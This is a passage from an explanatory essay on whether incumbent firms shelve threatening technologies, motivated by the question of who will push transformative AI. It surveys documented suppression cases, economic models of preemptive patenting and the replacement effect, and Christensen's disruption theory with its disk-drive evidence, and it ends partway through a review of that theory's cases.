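# Do incumbent firms shelve disruptive technologies, and which actors push transformative AI

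## What counts as shelving a technology

Shelving, or technology suppression, means keeping a working invention off the market. Critics have accused lamp makers, telephone monopolies, oil companies and drug firms of it for most of a century. The alleged motive is almost always to protect sales of the firm's existing products. Court records and company archives support some of these accusations, but others are folklore.

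A few large companies hold much of the money, computing power and research talent that advanced AI needs. Some of them, above all Google with its search advertising, depend on products that AI could replace. If established firms usually shelve technologies that threaten them, these companies might slow AI down or release it only in forms that leave their existing business intact. If they cannot shelve it because a rival would go ahead anyway, they will put the same money and talent into building it.

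### Incumbents, entrants and transformative AI

An incumbent is a firm already earning profits in the market that a new technology could change. An entrant is new to that market and has no sales there to protect. Both words describe a firm's place in a particular market, so which firms are threatened depends on the invention. An engine that halves fuel use, for example, would hurt an oil refiner but help a carmaker.

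Incumbents are suspected of shelving technologies because of cannibalisation, the loss of a firm's existing sales to its own new product. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), a law review article on suppressed technologies, gives a small example from the 1970s. The Romanoff Caviar Company developed a synthetic caviar that would have cost a quarter as much as the best real kind, and apparently never marketed it, because the US caviar market was small and Romanoff would have been competing with itself. Sara Moreira, who teaches strategy at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, makes the general point in Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026). Bringing an idea to market takes a great deal of time and money, and a market leader's new product will probably take sales from its old ones, which an entrant doesn't have.

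ITIF, a Washington think tank, objects in *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025) that this argument overlooks incremental innovation. It cites a study which found that most growth in total factor productivity (output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) from 1983 to 2013 came from incumbents improving their own products rather than from entrants with new ones. This is good evidence that big firms innovate, but weaker evidence that they don't shelve technologies, because an improvement rarely threatens the product it improves. For example, a telephone company can improve its telephones every year and still have a reason to shelve a device that would reduce calls.

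People usually call a technology of that second kind disruptive, meaning only that it threatens established firms. The management scholar Clayton Christensen used the word more narrowly, for products that start out worse by the measures mainstream customers care about and improve until they take the market.

Transformative AI is a term from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, writes that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much smaller. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history.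 In his charts, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than any that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

The definition still provides no clear test. Karnofsky's examples include systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would take for such advances to match the industrial revolution. This vagueness matters little for the question of incumbents, because AI on anything like that scale would threaten existing sales in most industries, including some that pay for its development.

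### Five things people call suppression

Saunders and Levine distinguish an invention, which a patent application describes, from an innovation, which is the invention's arrival on the market. Development comes between the two and turns a prototype into something a factory can make at a tolerable price. An owner who does not want to sell the product can also license others to sell it. A firm may lead at one of these steps and be absent from the next. Kodak's engineers, for example, built a digital camera decades before digital photography ruined the company's film business. Stories of buried inventions tend to treat these steps as one. A prototype in an archive proves that somebody invented something, but not that anyone could have manufactured it or was refused a licence.

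Suppose a company sells most of the receipt paper used in a country's shops. One of its engineers builds a device that sends receipts to customers' phones. Twelve years later, no shop can buy the device as a separate product. A journalist finds the prototype and writes that the paper company buried it.

The journalist may be right in the full sense. The company patented the device, refused to license it to a software firm, and sued when that firm built its own version. Saunders and Levine divide this kind of blocking of a working technology into five tactics: filing baseless lawsuits, refusing to use or license a patent, abusing patents through pools and thickets, buying a rival to stop its work, and taking an exclusive licence on an invention without using it. Buying a licence and not using it can be rational. *Patent Licensing and Strategic Shelving* (2025) models a firm that pays for a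 technology it never uses because the exclusive licence keeps a competitor from using it.

The company may instead have kept the prototype off the market because phone receipts would reduce its paper sales, without patenting anything or suing anyone. Outsiders would then still have been free to build such a device, and would have lost only the head start they would have gained from seeing one on sale.

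Or the company could have offered shops phone receipts all along, but only as an extra on a contract for paper rolls, with the till still printing a paper copy each time. It could then truthfully say that it launched the product, even though it withheld the version that would have replaced paper. This kind of shelving is therefore easy to miss in a list of who launched what and when.

The managers may also have underrated the technology. In that case, they watched the demonstration, decided that shoppers would always want paper, and moved the engineer to other work. They were not trying to protect sales of the rolls, because they did not see that the technology threatened those sales.

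They may have been right to drop it. In the year of the demonstration, few shoppers owned a phone that could show a receipt, and sending each message cost more than printing a paper receipt. Saunders and Levine call it sound business judgement to drop an invention because production costs are too high, demand has faded, or a later invention has overtaken it. They reserve "suppression" for intentional nonuse combined with a refusal to license, where the aim is to stifle competition.

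In all five versions, the journalist finds the same prototype, and the device stays out of shops for twelve years. The versions differ in what would bring it to market. Managers who underrated the device will change course once somebody shows them that customers want it, and managers who judged it correctly will change course when phones get cheap. A company that is blocking others can hold out until its patent expires or a court intervenes. Forecasting how an incumbent will treat AI requires knowing which of these cases applies.

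### Four questions for every case

Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Did the technology work at a price people would pay?
2. Did managers know that it threatened existing sales?
3. Did they choose not to sell or license it?
4. Could others bring it to market anyway?

| Version of the receipt story | Worked at a fair price? | Managers knew the threat? | Chose not to sell or license? | Others could go ahead? |
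|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, while the patent holds |
| Keeping it in-house | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after inventing it themselves |
| Selling it only as an add-on | Yes | Yes | In part | Usually |
| Underrating it | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| Judging it unready | Not yet | Either | Yes | Yes, but they would lose money |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Whether a technology worked depends on its state in the year of the decision, and later success at another firm, with cheaper parts and different customers, is weak evidence that it worked then. Establishing what managers knew takes memos or testimony. Whether others could go ahead with the technology matters least for judging guilt and most for judging the effect on the world, since a firm that buries an invention its rivals can copy mostly hurts itself.

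Saunders and Levine found about forty documented cases of suppression and studied twenty closely. They had hoped to predict when suppression happens, but gave up because it depended on dozens of factors. They had also expected suppression to be more common for radical inventions, but found every type of invention among their cases. They did not check whether anyone had commercialised the technologies elsewhere or try to judge whether the technologies were any good, so the first and last questions on the list remain open for many of their cases.

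An incumbent can also slow a field without shelving anything. According to *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (2025), a working paper on the US economy, large firms that dominate the market for researchers can hire them partly to keep them from challengers. The mechanism depends on the supply of researchers barely responding to pay, so that each one an incumbent hires leaves fewer for challengers. It leaves no shelved prototype to find, because the technology was never built. In the US data, higher research spending by incumbents is correlated with slower productivity growth in their sector and longer survival of the incumbents themselves. The idea matters for AI because skilled researchers are scarce.

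### Inventions that never worked

Free-energy suppression is the belief that governments and corporations are hiding devices, including perpetual motion machines, that provide pollution-free power at no cost. Believers answer three of the questions by claiming that oil companies know the machines are a threat, choose to withhold them, and stop everyone else from selling them. The claim fails because the machines do not work.

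One such machine, a generator that its inventor said put out more energy than it took in, was tested in a laboratory. Joseph Newman of Mississippi applied for a US patent on it in 1980. The Patent Office refused, Newman sued, and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, tested the device under court orders. *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) describes a battery pack driving a rotating magnet and a large coil of wire. The bureau compared the power drawn from the batteries with the power delivered to a resistor connected across the coil, measuring each by at least two largely independent methods. Input exceeded output under every condition. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal in *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), noting that efficiency ranged from 27 to 77 per cent in 77 measurements.

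Newman's side objected that the laboratory had never measured battery life and had filtered out sharp spikes of current that they said might be recharging the batteries. The court found that the laboratory had no reason to measure anything else. Hebner had asked Newman where to measure the output, but on his lawyer's advice Newman had declined to answer.

The 200-mile-per-gallon carburettor is a harder case, because no one ever tested it properly. Charles Pogue, a Canadian inventor, patented a device in the 1930s that supposedly vaporised petrol completely before burning it, and a trade magazine printed glowing reports in 1936 that Pogue later denied. The fact-checking site Snopes found that Pogue let no reputable observer watch the carburettor run or measure its results. When it never went on sale, believers took that as proof that somebody had bought it up. Snopes adds that carmakers had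 no stake in how much fuel a car burns and would have competed to sell the device. Oil companies did have a motive to suppress it, but that isn't evidence of shelving unless the carburettor worked. Saunders and Levine nonetheless list Pogue's device in their account of suppressed car inventions, citing the 1936 magazine report.

### What the record leaves out

Some sceptics deny that firms shelve valuable inventions. An opinion piece from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education argues that hiding such an invention means giving up so much income that owners quickly bring it to market. It adds that nobody has ever found an amazing invention in a secret warehouse. The first argument has force, but it assumes that the invention would earn its owner more than it destroyed in existing sales, which might not be true in cases of cannibalisation. The second is close to false. In the 1930s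 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, built a magnetic sound recorder that the company chose not to sell. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the work came to light only in the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives.

We know about the Hickman case only because the notebook survived. This creates a selection problem, since we can't count technologies that were hidden completely. Only governments give some idea of how many inventions are kept secret. The US can impose secrecy orders on patent applications that it considers sensitive, and 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page. Those orders hide inventions for security reasons, and no one publishes a similar figure for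 companies.

The law also skews the record. US courts have generally treated leaving a patent unused as the owner's right, so others have little reason to sue a firm that shelves its own invention. Several of the lawsuits that Saunders and Levine describe came from outside inventors who had sold or licensed a device to a large company that then did little with it. Evidence from lawsuits is thinnest for inventions made inside firms, where most AI research happens.

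Famous cases distort the picture in the other direction, because people remember incumbents that ignored an invention and lost their market to it more than those that dropped a bad idea or adopted a good one on time. Even the well-known failures may not fit the lesson drawn from them. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined 77 cases that Christensen and co-authors had presented as disruption and found all four features of disruption theory in only 9 per cent, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2015).

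A partial remedy is to start from a full list of products or firms, compiled without regard to outcome. Moreira and colleagues matched about 1.4 million consumer products, on sale between 2006 and 2015, to US patents. According to Kellogg Insight, additional patents were associated with far fewer new products at firms with a large market share than at small ones, and when market leaders patented more, smaller firms in the same segment introduced fewer new products. Blocking across the consumer economy would produce this pattern. But the data cannot show why a particular patent went unused, and some of the unused patents must cover ideas that managers rightly judged unready. Consumer products such as detergent and breakfast cereal are also very different from AI.

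## When a firm gains by holding a technology back: the economic models

A firm that shelves a working technology gives up whatever it could have earned by selling it. Most economic research on when this is profitable builds on three papers. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the monopolist may still pay more than the outsider to own it. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum found that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the outsider often invents first. The papers make different assumptions about who can invent, how predictable research is and how much a patent protects, which is why their results seem to conflict.

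An invented example makes the models easier to compare. A monopolist expects to earn $100 million from its existing product over the rest of that product's life. If it also sold a new product, which would take many of the old one's customers, it would earn $120 million from the two together, before paying $30 million to launch the new one. If a newcomer sold the new product instead, the newcomer would earn $60 million before paying the same launch cost, and the monopolist would earn $30 million.

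### The replacement effect

Suppose for now that no newcomer can enter. The monopolist already expects to take in 100. Launching the new product would raise that to 120 but cost 30, leaving 90, so the firm does not launch it. A newcomer would have no old sales to lose. If it could enter, it would take in 60, pay 30 and keep 30, so it would launch, even though the monopolist could earn far more with the same product.

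Arrow's own model concerned a cheaper way of making an existing product. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, lists what it assumes. The invention cuts the cost of each unit from a higher to a lower figure, and its inventor has a perfect and permanent patent. Arrow compared a monopolist that nobody can challenge with an inventor in a competitive industry, where firms earn nothing beyond their costs from the old method. If the invention is good enough, the old method stops mattering, and whoever holds the patent can charge the full monopoly price. Economists call such an invention drastic. The competitive inventor then gains the whole of the new monopoly profit, and the monopolist gains only the increase:

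new profit − old profit < new profit

The two sides differ by the old profit, which the monopolist merely replaces. The economist Jean Tirole therefore called this the "replacement effect".

The result also holds for smaller inventions. The outsider then cannot charge more than the old unit cost, because anyone could go back to the old method. It therefore earns the cost saving on every unit that a competitive industry would sell. The monopolist gains at most the same saving on each unit it sells, and it sells fewer units because it keeps its price high.

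The effect can be large. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, attributes at least 51 per cent of incumbents' lag behind entrants in disk drives to cannibalisation. But Arrow's monopolist faces no rival, even for the new technology, so it has a reason to neglect the invention but no need to stop others from selling it.

### Paying to keep a newcomer out

A monopolist may buy a patent it won't use if a newcomer could otherwise get it. If the newcomer gets the patent, the monopolist's profit drops from 100 to 30, so owning the patent is worth 70 to the monopolist. The newcomer will pay at most 30, its profit after launch costs, so the monopolist wins by bidding slightly more. Launching would still add 20 at a cost of 30, so the monopolist leaves the patent unused. It ends up with a little under 70, compared with 30 if the newcomer had entered.

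Gilbert and Newbery modelled a patent race as an auction of this kind. The firm that commits the most money to research gets the patent, with certainty, and the patent is the only way into the market. Gilbert explained the model in a chapter of *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis* (Salop, 1981), a volume of papers from a conference at the US Federal Trade Commission. The monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever

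monopoly profit − incumbent's profit after entry > newcomer's profit

or, moving one term across, whenever a monopoly earns more than the two competing firms would earn between them. In the example, after launch costs, that is 100 against 30 + 30. The condition holds in most markets because competition lowers prices.

Preemption alone does not lead to shelving. If the launch cost only 10, the monopolist would still buy the patent to keep a rival out, but would then sell the new product, because 110 is more than 100. Gilbert's chapter describes a case where the patent does go unused. The new product costs the same to make as the old one, appeals to the same customers and still needs money to develop, so the owner of the old product gains nothing by selling it but loses a great deal if somebody else does. Gilbert adds that the motive to buy the patent and not use it can be even stronger when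 the new technology is worse than the old, because entry would then both lower prices and raise costs. An unused patent is therefore weak evidence that the public missed out on a better product.

Preemption also brings invention forward. The monopolist has to patent before the newcomer could, so it must spend more on research and spend it sooner. Without uncertainty, a monopolist safe from entry would never pay to invent something and leave it idle, because it could wait to invent it until it was ready to use it. The threat of entry gives it a reason to invent early and shelve the result. The research can also be wasteful. With 70 at stake, the monopolist in the example could profitably spend 60 on work that a rival could do for 30. Gilbert called this "the worst of all worlds", because the monopoly profit pays for duplicated effort that mainly excludes a competitor.

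### More than one way in

The auction has a single patent for sale. Suppose instead that several rivals have each found their own way to make the new product, and that no patent covers all the routes. Each must receive at least 30 to stay out, since each could keep 30 by being the only entrant. Buying out two rivals costs the monopolist 60, which is less than the 70 it is protecting. Buying out three costs 90, which is more than 70, and buying out only two of the three would be pointless because the third would enter anyway.

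Gilbert thought a competitor could generally design around a patent without losing many customers. Two toasters, for example, can work equally well without infringing each other's patents. Where a market offers many such alternatives, preemptive patenting is "about as effective as holding back a flood with a sieve". Gilbert concluded in Salop's volume that the range of alternatives rules out preemption in the vast majority of industries, though it could matter in exceptional ones.

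Employees who leave can also create competition. A dominant firm can outbid its rivals for one essential researcher, but many workers know enough to make some profit by leaving, and Gilbert argued that the firm could not afford to pay each of them the most they could earn elsewhere. When the relevant knowledge is widely spread, defensive hiring therefore becomes too expensive, just as buying out many rivals does.

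Once a rival has entered, the monopolist has more to gain from launching the new product, even though the technology has not improved. Suppose it earns 65 if it launches its own version and 30 if it does not. The launch costs 30, which leaves it with 35 if it launches, so it does. Not counting that cost, launching adds 35 to its earnings, compared with 20 before the rival entered. The gain was smaller then because most of what the new product earned would have come out of the monopolist's own old sales, many of which the rival has now taken.

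A rival that anticipates this will expect to earn less from entry. If its earnings fall from 60 to 50 once both firms sell the new product, it keeps 20 after costs, so the monopolist can buy it off more cheaply. The monopolist also has slightly less to protect, since entry now leaves it with 35. Being able to retaliate therefore lets the monopolist buy off more rivals, but only up to a limit. It could pay off three such rivals for 60 in total, but a fourth would raise the total to 80, more than the 65 at stake.

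### When research is a gamble

In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the bigger spender always wins. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* replaces the auction with a race between an incumbent and a challenger, each of which chooses how fast to spend on research. Faster spending makes a firm more likely to make the discovery in any given month but doesn't guarantee that it will be first. The first discovery ends the race. In the clearest case, the invention is drastic, so the winner takes the whole market.

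Each firm raises its spending until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. What a discovery brings in is the value of winning minus the value of still being in the race, because winning ends the race. Both firms value winning equally. But the incumbent collects profits from its old product for as long as the race lasts, so being in the race is worth more to it:

value of winning − incumbent's value of racing < value of winning − challenger's value of racing

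The incumbent therefore spends less than the challenger and makes the discovery less than half the time.

If the new product in the example makes the old one worthless, whoever finds it first earns 120 and the other firm earns nothing. If no rival were close, the incumbent would gain only 20 by finding it, because it would give up the 100 it already earns. If a rival were certain to find it tomorrow, the incumbent would lose its 100 either way, so finding it today would be worth nearly the full 120. Real races fall between these two cases, and in them the incumbent always has a little less to gain than the challenger, which gains 120 in every case.

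A firm can shelve only a technology it owns, so one that usually loses the race to innovate will seldom be able to shelve the result unless it buys the winner. Reinganum concluded that persistent monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

That conclusion is strongest for radical inventions. When the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent again faces the threat of a price war and has a motive to preempt the challenger. Gilbert's survey reports that it is not difficult to construct examples in which an incumbent spends more than twice as much on research as a potential entrant. Gilbert and Newbery replied in 1984 that Reinganum had changed the timing of the firms' decisions as well as adding uncertainty. Their incumbent could commit in advance to whatever spending would keep the challenger out, while Reinganum's firms choose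 their spending at the same time.

Another weakness of her model is that a company's chance of success this month depends only on this month's spending and not on anything it learned before, so neither firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts this with models that have no uncertainty, in which the smallest lead is enough to preempt a rival. When experience matters and discovery is still uncertain, the leader may try to extend its lead, or it may rely on what it already knows while the follower spends more to catch up. So the models give no general rule about which firm wins a long research race.

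### Conditions for shelving

In the example, the monopolist buys and shelves the new product only if four conditions hold: it can get exclusive control, few rivals have their own routes to such a product, its existing profit is large, and the new product would add little to that profit. Changing one number at a time shows how much the result depends on each condition.

| Change to the example | The monopolist's sum | Result |
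|---|---|---|
| None: one patent, one rival | Pays just over 30 to protect 70; launching would add 20 for 30 | Buys and shelves |
| Rivals can design around the patent | Paying 30 protects nothing | A rival launches |
| Three rivals with separate routes | 90 to protect 70 | A rival launches |
| The old product earns 80, not 100 | Launching adds 40 for 30 | Buys and launches |
| The two products together earn 140, not 120 | Launching adds 40 for 30 | Buys and launches |

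With the other figures unchanged, the monopolist gains by launching, even when nobody threatens it, if selling both products would earn it more than 130. The total may well fall short of 130 if the technology mostly takes over existing sales, but it can easily exceed 130 if the technology also opens up new markets. A firm is therefore unlikely to shelve a very valuable invention that it can sell itself.

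A radical invention that falls short is also harder to keep off the market. Suppose a newcomer with the invention would take the whole market and earn 120, while the monopolist would lose its profit of 100. After allowing for launch costs, the newcomer would pay up to 90 for the patent. The monopolist could outbid it, but would spend almost all the profit it was trying to protect. If a second rival could develop the technology independently, buying the patent would no longer protect that profit. For AI, the number of companies able to build the most advanced systems independently therefore matters more than whether any one of them would prefer to wait.

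### Bargaining, several products and several incumbents

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, firms compete for the patent and never trade it afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that their result depends on this assumption. If owners can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, and preemptive patenting never occurs. The market still ends up as a monopoly, because one firm then buys the other's patent, but Salant saw no reason to expect the incumbent to be the buyer.

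In the example, the newcomer could invent and patent the product, then offer the patent to the monopolist for between 30 and 70. This changes who does the research and who gets the money, but the product still stays off the market. Together the firms earn 100 if the patent stays unused, 90 if one firm sells both products, and 60 if they compete. If they can bargain freely, they will choose the 100 and negotiate how to divide it, without the customers, who would have gained from competition.

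*Creative Destruction and Productive Preemption*, which uses data on patents granted to small firms and individuals, finds that owners often sell high-quality inventions and that buyers bid against each other for them. In its model, entrepreneurs put more effort into high-quality inventions because a buyer might purchase them preemptively. A sale does not show that the buyer shelved the invention, since high-quality inventions are also the most worth using.

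Bargaining usually meets obstacles, however. A buyer cannot judge an invention without seeing it, but has less reason to pay once it has. Competition law can also get in the way. In a 1963 case against the sewing-machine maker Singer, the US Supreme Court treated buying an exclusive licence as an exclusionary act when an ordinary one would have protected the firm well enough. Gilbert's chapter notes that if incumbents cannot buy rivals' patents, they have more reason to do the research themselves and invent first.

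The example also assumes a fixed total of 120 for selling both the old product and the new one. Real firms can often do better by pricing the two differently, charging eager customers more for the new version and keeping thrifty customers on the old one. If that raised the total from 120 to 140, the monopolist would launch the new product. Gilbert's survey cites a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than a competitor would because it can price this way, even though every customer prefers the new product. The replacement effect is therefore more dependable for cheaper production methods, or for products that make their predecessors obsolete, than for new products in general.

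The assumption of a single incumbent matters even more. Suppose that three established firms share the 100 equally and would share the remaining 30 after entry. Entry would cost each of them about 23, so none will pay 30 alone for a patent that protects all three, though together they would gain by paying it. Gilbert cites a related result by John Vickers that where several incumbents compete and the improvement is small, a newcomer has more reason than any of them to bid for it. Established firms could buy the patent jointly, but competition authorities may well oppose such cooperation against an entrant.

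Finally, a firm may leave a patent unused, or "sleeping", without meaning to exclude anyone. *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing* treats a patent as an option to launch later and shows that uncertainty about costs and demand can be reason enough to wait. If the launch cost of 30 might fall to 10 in a few years, the monopolist in the example would sensibly wait, even with no rival in sight. The paper also finds that forcing firms to develop sleeping patents would probably weaken their incentive to do research.

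### Keeping the old technology to discourage entry

A firm can gain by avoiding a new technology even if it doesn't own every route to it. *The Profitable Suppression of Inventions* (2007), by the economists Anthony Creane and Kaz Miyagiwa, starts from the puzzle of why AT&T paid for a world-class laboratory but was slow to use its inventions. In their model, the entrant can use only the old technology, perhaps because the patent on it has expired. The incumbent can switch to a better one at no cost, but it may keep the old technology because doing so makes entry less profitable.

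The argument depends on unpredictable production costs. Suppose the old method uses a lot of copper and the new one does not. If the incumbent keeps the old method, a fall in the copper price leads both firms to produce more. This lowers the price of the product, so the entrant gains less than it would if the incumbent had switched. When copper is expensive, the incumbent cuts back too, so the entrant loses less. But profit in this model rises with the square of output, so the entrant gives up more profit when copper is cheap than it saves when copper is expensive. The paper's abstract describes this as exposing the entrant to greater risk, but in the model it lowers the entrant's average profit.

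*Forgoing invention to deter entry*, a later version, gives the formulas. Let *a* be the average cost of making a unit with the old technology, *b* the average with the new one, and *s²* the variance of the old cost, a measure of how much it fluctuates. With a simple demand curve, in which the price is 1 minus total output, the entrant expects to earn, before paying its cost of entry:

- (1 − *a*)²/9 + *s²*/9 if the incumbent keeps the old technology;
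- (1 − 2*a* + *b*)²/9 + *s²*/4 if the incumbent switches.

Switching makes the incumbent a tougher competitor, which lowers the first term. It also means the incumbent no longer shares the entrant's cost swings, which raises the second. If the second effect is larger, then for some range of entry costs the entrant comes in only if the incumbent switches. Within that range, the incumbent may prefer to keep its old technology and its monopoly. Outside it, the incumbent's choice doesn't affect entry, so it adopts the better technology.

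The range is narrow. If the old technology's cost averages 0.4 and typically varies by 0.1 either way, the formulas imply that the entrant prefers the incumbent to switch only when the new technology cuts average costs by less than about 3 per cent. Even if it saved almost nothing, the entry costs at which the incumbent's choice determines whether the entrant enters would span only about 3 per cent of the entrant's expected profit. The mechanism could explain why a monopolist passed up a modest improvement, but it is a weak explanation for shelving a much better technology.

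It also requires the incumbent to commit to the old technology. Once the entrant has paid to enter, the incumbent would usually do better with the cheaper technology, just as the monopolist in the worked example launches once a rival has arrived. An entrant that knew the incumbent could switch later would not be deterred by its use of the old technology today. Creane and Miyagiwa assume this commitment, which is plausible for a telephone network that takes decades to replace but much less so for software.

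Creane and Miyagiwa's basic model describes a firm that declines to develop a technology, rather than one that shelves a finished technology. Shelving can occur when the incumbent learns the entrant's costs only after the invention exists, because it may then find that using the technology would invite entry. Creane and Miyagiwa suggest several historical examples, including AT&T's delay with dial telephones and General Electric's with fluorescent bulbs, but do not test whether shared cost swings contributed to them.

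## Christensen's innovator's dilemma and its critics

The monopolist in the economic models knows what a new product would earn and how much old profit it would replace, but Christensen was interested in managers who don't. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) tries to explain why well-run companies lose their markets to newcomers whose products are worse at first. Christensen argues that managers can neglect a new product without deliberately suppressing it, because good managers listen to their customers and put money where it earns most.

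### How good management produces neglect

Christensen called an innovation sustaining if it improves a product by the measures that its main customers already use. Most new technologies are sustaining, and some are very hard to develop. Christensen thought that even radical sustaining innovations seldom bring down an established firm (Konno, 2026, *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory*). A disruptive product starts out worse by the main customers' measures, but it is usually cheaper, smaller or easier to use, which appeals to a few customers outside the main market.

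Suppose engineers at a leading firm build such a product. The sales staff show it to existing customers, who have no use for it, so senior managers receive a forecast of a small market and, because the product is cheap, a thin margin on each sale. The managers give money and engineers to projects that the firm's largest customers have asked for instead, and they do the same the next year. The firm can shelve the product this way without anyone forbidding it or even seeing it as a danger to the main business.

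A small market is big enough for a newcomer, which sells the product to the people who do want it and keeps improving it. Meanwhile, Christensen argued, established products nearly always improve faster than customers can use the improvements, so they end up offering more than most buyers need. He called this overshooting. The newcomer's product may still be worse, but once it is good enough for the main market, buyers switch because it costs less or is more convenient. By then the newcomer has years of experience making it.

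Christensen based his theory on the disk drive industry. In *How Can Great Firms Fail?*, the first chapter of the book, he recalls that a friend advised him to study drive makers because they were the closest thing in business to fruit flies, whose generations pass within a day. Manufacturers kept making smaller drives. Each new size at first held less data than the one before it, and its first buyers were usually makers of a smaller kind of computer.

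| Drive size | First main use | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| 14-inch | Mainframes | Large integrated firms such as IBM and Control Data |
| 8-inch | Minicomputers | Newcomers, including Quantum |
| 5.25-inch | Desktop computers | Seagate, a newcomer |
| 3.5-inch | Portable computers | Rodime, a Scottish start-up, then Conner Peripherals and Quantum |
| 2.5-inch | Notebooks | Conner Peripherals, already a leader in 3.5-inch drives |

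In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Christensen (1993) compared the growth in the disk capacity buyers needed with the growth in the capacity each size of drive offered. He measured demand by the capacity of the disk that came with the median-priced computer in each class each year, and supply by the average capacity of all models introduced in each drive size that year. Capacity grew faster than demand, so a drive size that held too little for desktop computers in one year could hold enough a few years later.

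Seagate's case illustrates how the budget process works. In Christensen's telling, its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985 and showed them to makers of desktop computers, who wanted more capacity and did not need a smaller drive. Sales forecasts fell, and executives cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals built its business by selling 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. Seagate did not launch its own until 1988, when the smaller drives were already taking its desktop sales.

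Seagate did shelve a working technology for a few years, mainly because its customers did not want it, but it could not stop other firms from going ahead. Christensen added that a product that finds new uses need not take sales from a firm's older products. But a firm that waits until the product enters its main market will sell it mostly to its existing customers, so waiting brings about the cannibalisation it feared.

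A start-up called Prairietek was the first to sell a 2.5-inch drive, but Conner took nearly the whole market within about a year. Conner's engineers had to rearrange the drive much as earlier engineers had, but this time the buyers were portable-computer makers that Conner already supplied, so the smaller drive was a sustaining innovation for Conner.

Konno reports that Christensen counted 116 new disk-drive technologies, of which 111 were sustaining and five disruptive. Established firms led in all of the sustaining ones, and newcomers led in all five disruptive ones. Five cases is a small base for a general theory, and some of the classifications are debatable. Quantum, for example, made 8-inch drives and almost completely missed the 5.25-inch generation. It recovered with a 3.5-inch product from Plus Development, a partly owned subsidiary whose executives then took over Quantum. Christensen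 regarded the result as essentially a new company, but one could also call it an incumbent that adapted. The 1993 article also excludes drive makers that belonged to computer manufacturers, including IBM, from its comparison of established firms and newcomers, because their parents' computer businesses largely determined their choices.

### When the parts stay the same

In Christensen's account, the firm's customers steer it away from the new product. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, had already found a different obstacle in how a firm organises its engineering. They distinguish knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together. For a maker of large ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation, while central air conditioning is a radical one because it requires compressors and refrigerants the firm has never made. A portable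 fan is what they call an architectural innovation, which changes how the parts fit together but not the basic idea behind each part. It uses much the same blade, motor and controls, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, inside a light housing, so the size of one part affects the others in new ways.

Changes in how a product's parts fit together are difficult for firms partly because they look minor. Once an industry has settled on a standard design, its engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and work on improving each one. Firms come to organise themselves around the design. The motor team, for example, learns which questions to ask the blade team and which it can safely ignore. When somebody rearranges the product, some of these habits become wrong. Most of what the firm knows still applies, so its engineers are slow to find out what no longer does.

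In the mid-1950s, engineers at RCA, then a leading American radio maker, built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony used the idea to enter the US market, and for many years RCA licensed technology to Sony for Sony's radios, which RCA struggled to match. RCA passes one test for suppression because it had a working prototype and did not sell it, but it fails another because it licensed its technology to a competitor that sold such radios.

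Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The firms that led one generation of these machines usually invested heavily in the next and still lost their lead. Neither shelving nor a budget process that underfunds new products easily explains this.

Christensen tested whether the same problem explained the disk-drive results. If established firms' engineers were stuck in an old way of designing drives, they should have got less performance than newcomers out of the same components, but he found no statistically significant difference. In disk drives, at least, the established firms knew how to build the new product, so the explanation must lie in what they chose to build. Established firms in the silicon-printing industry had chosen to build the new product but could not do it well. Incumbents arrived late in both industries, but more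 money for the project would have helped only in disk drives.

### Checking the 77 cases

The most direct test of the theory is King and Baatartogtokh's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. It examines Christensen's own examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel with Michael Raynor, *The Innovator's Solution*. King and Baatartogtokh asked people who knew the industries whether the leading firms had been improving their products, whether the improvements exceeded what most customers could absorb, whether the firms could have made a simpler and cheaper product at a profit, and whether they floundered. They mentioned disruption only at the end of each interview, so that the theory would not colour the answers.

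| Element of the theory | Cases where experts saw it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 of 77 |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 |
| The firms were able to respond | 47 |
| The firms floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

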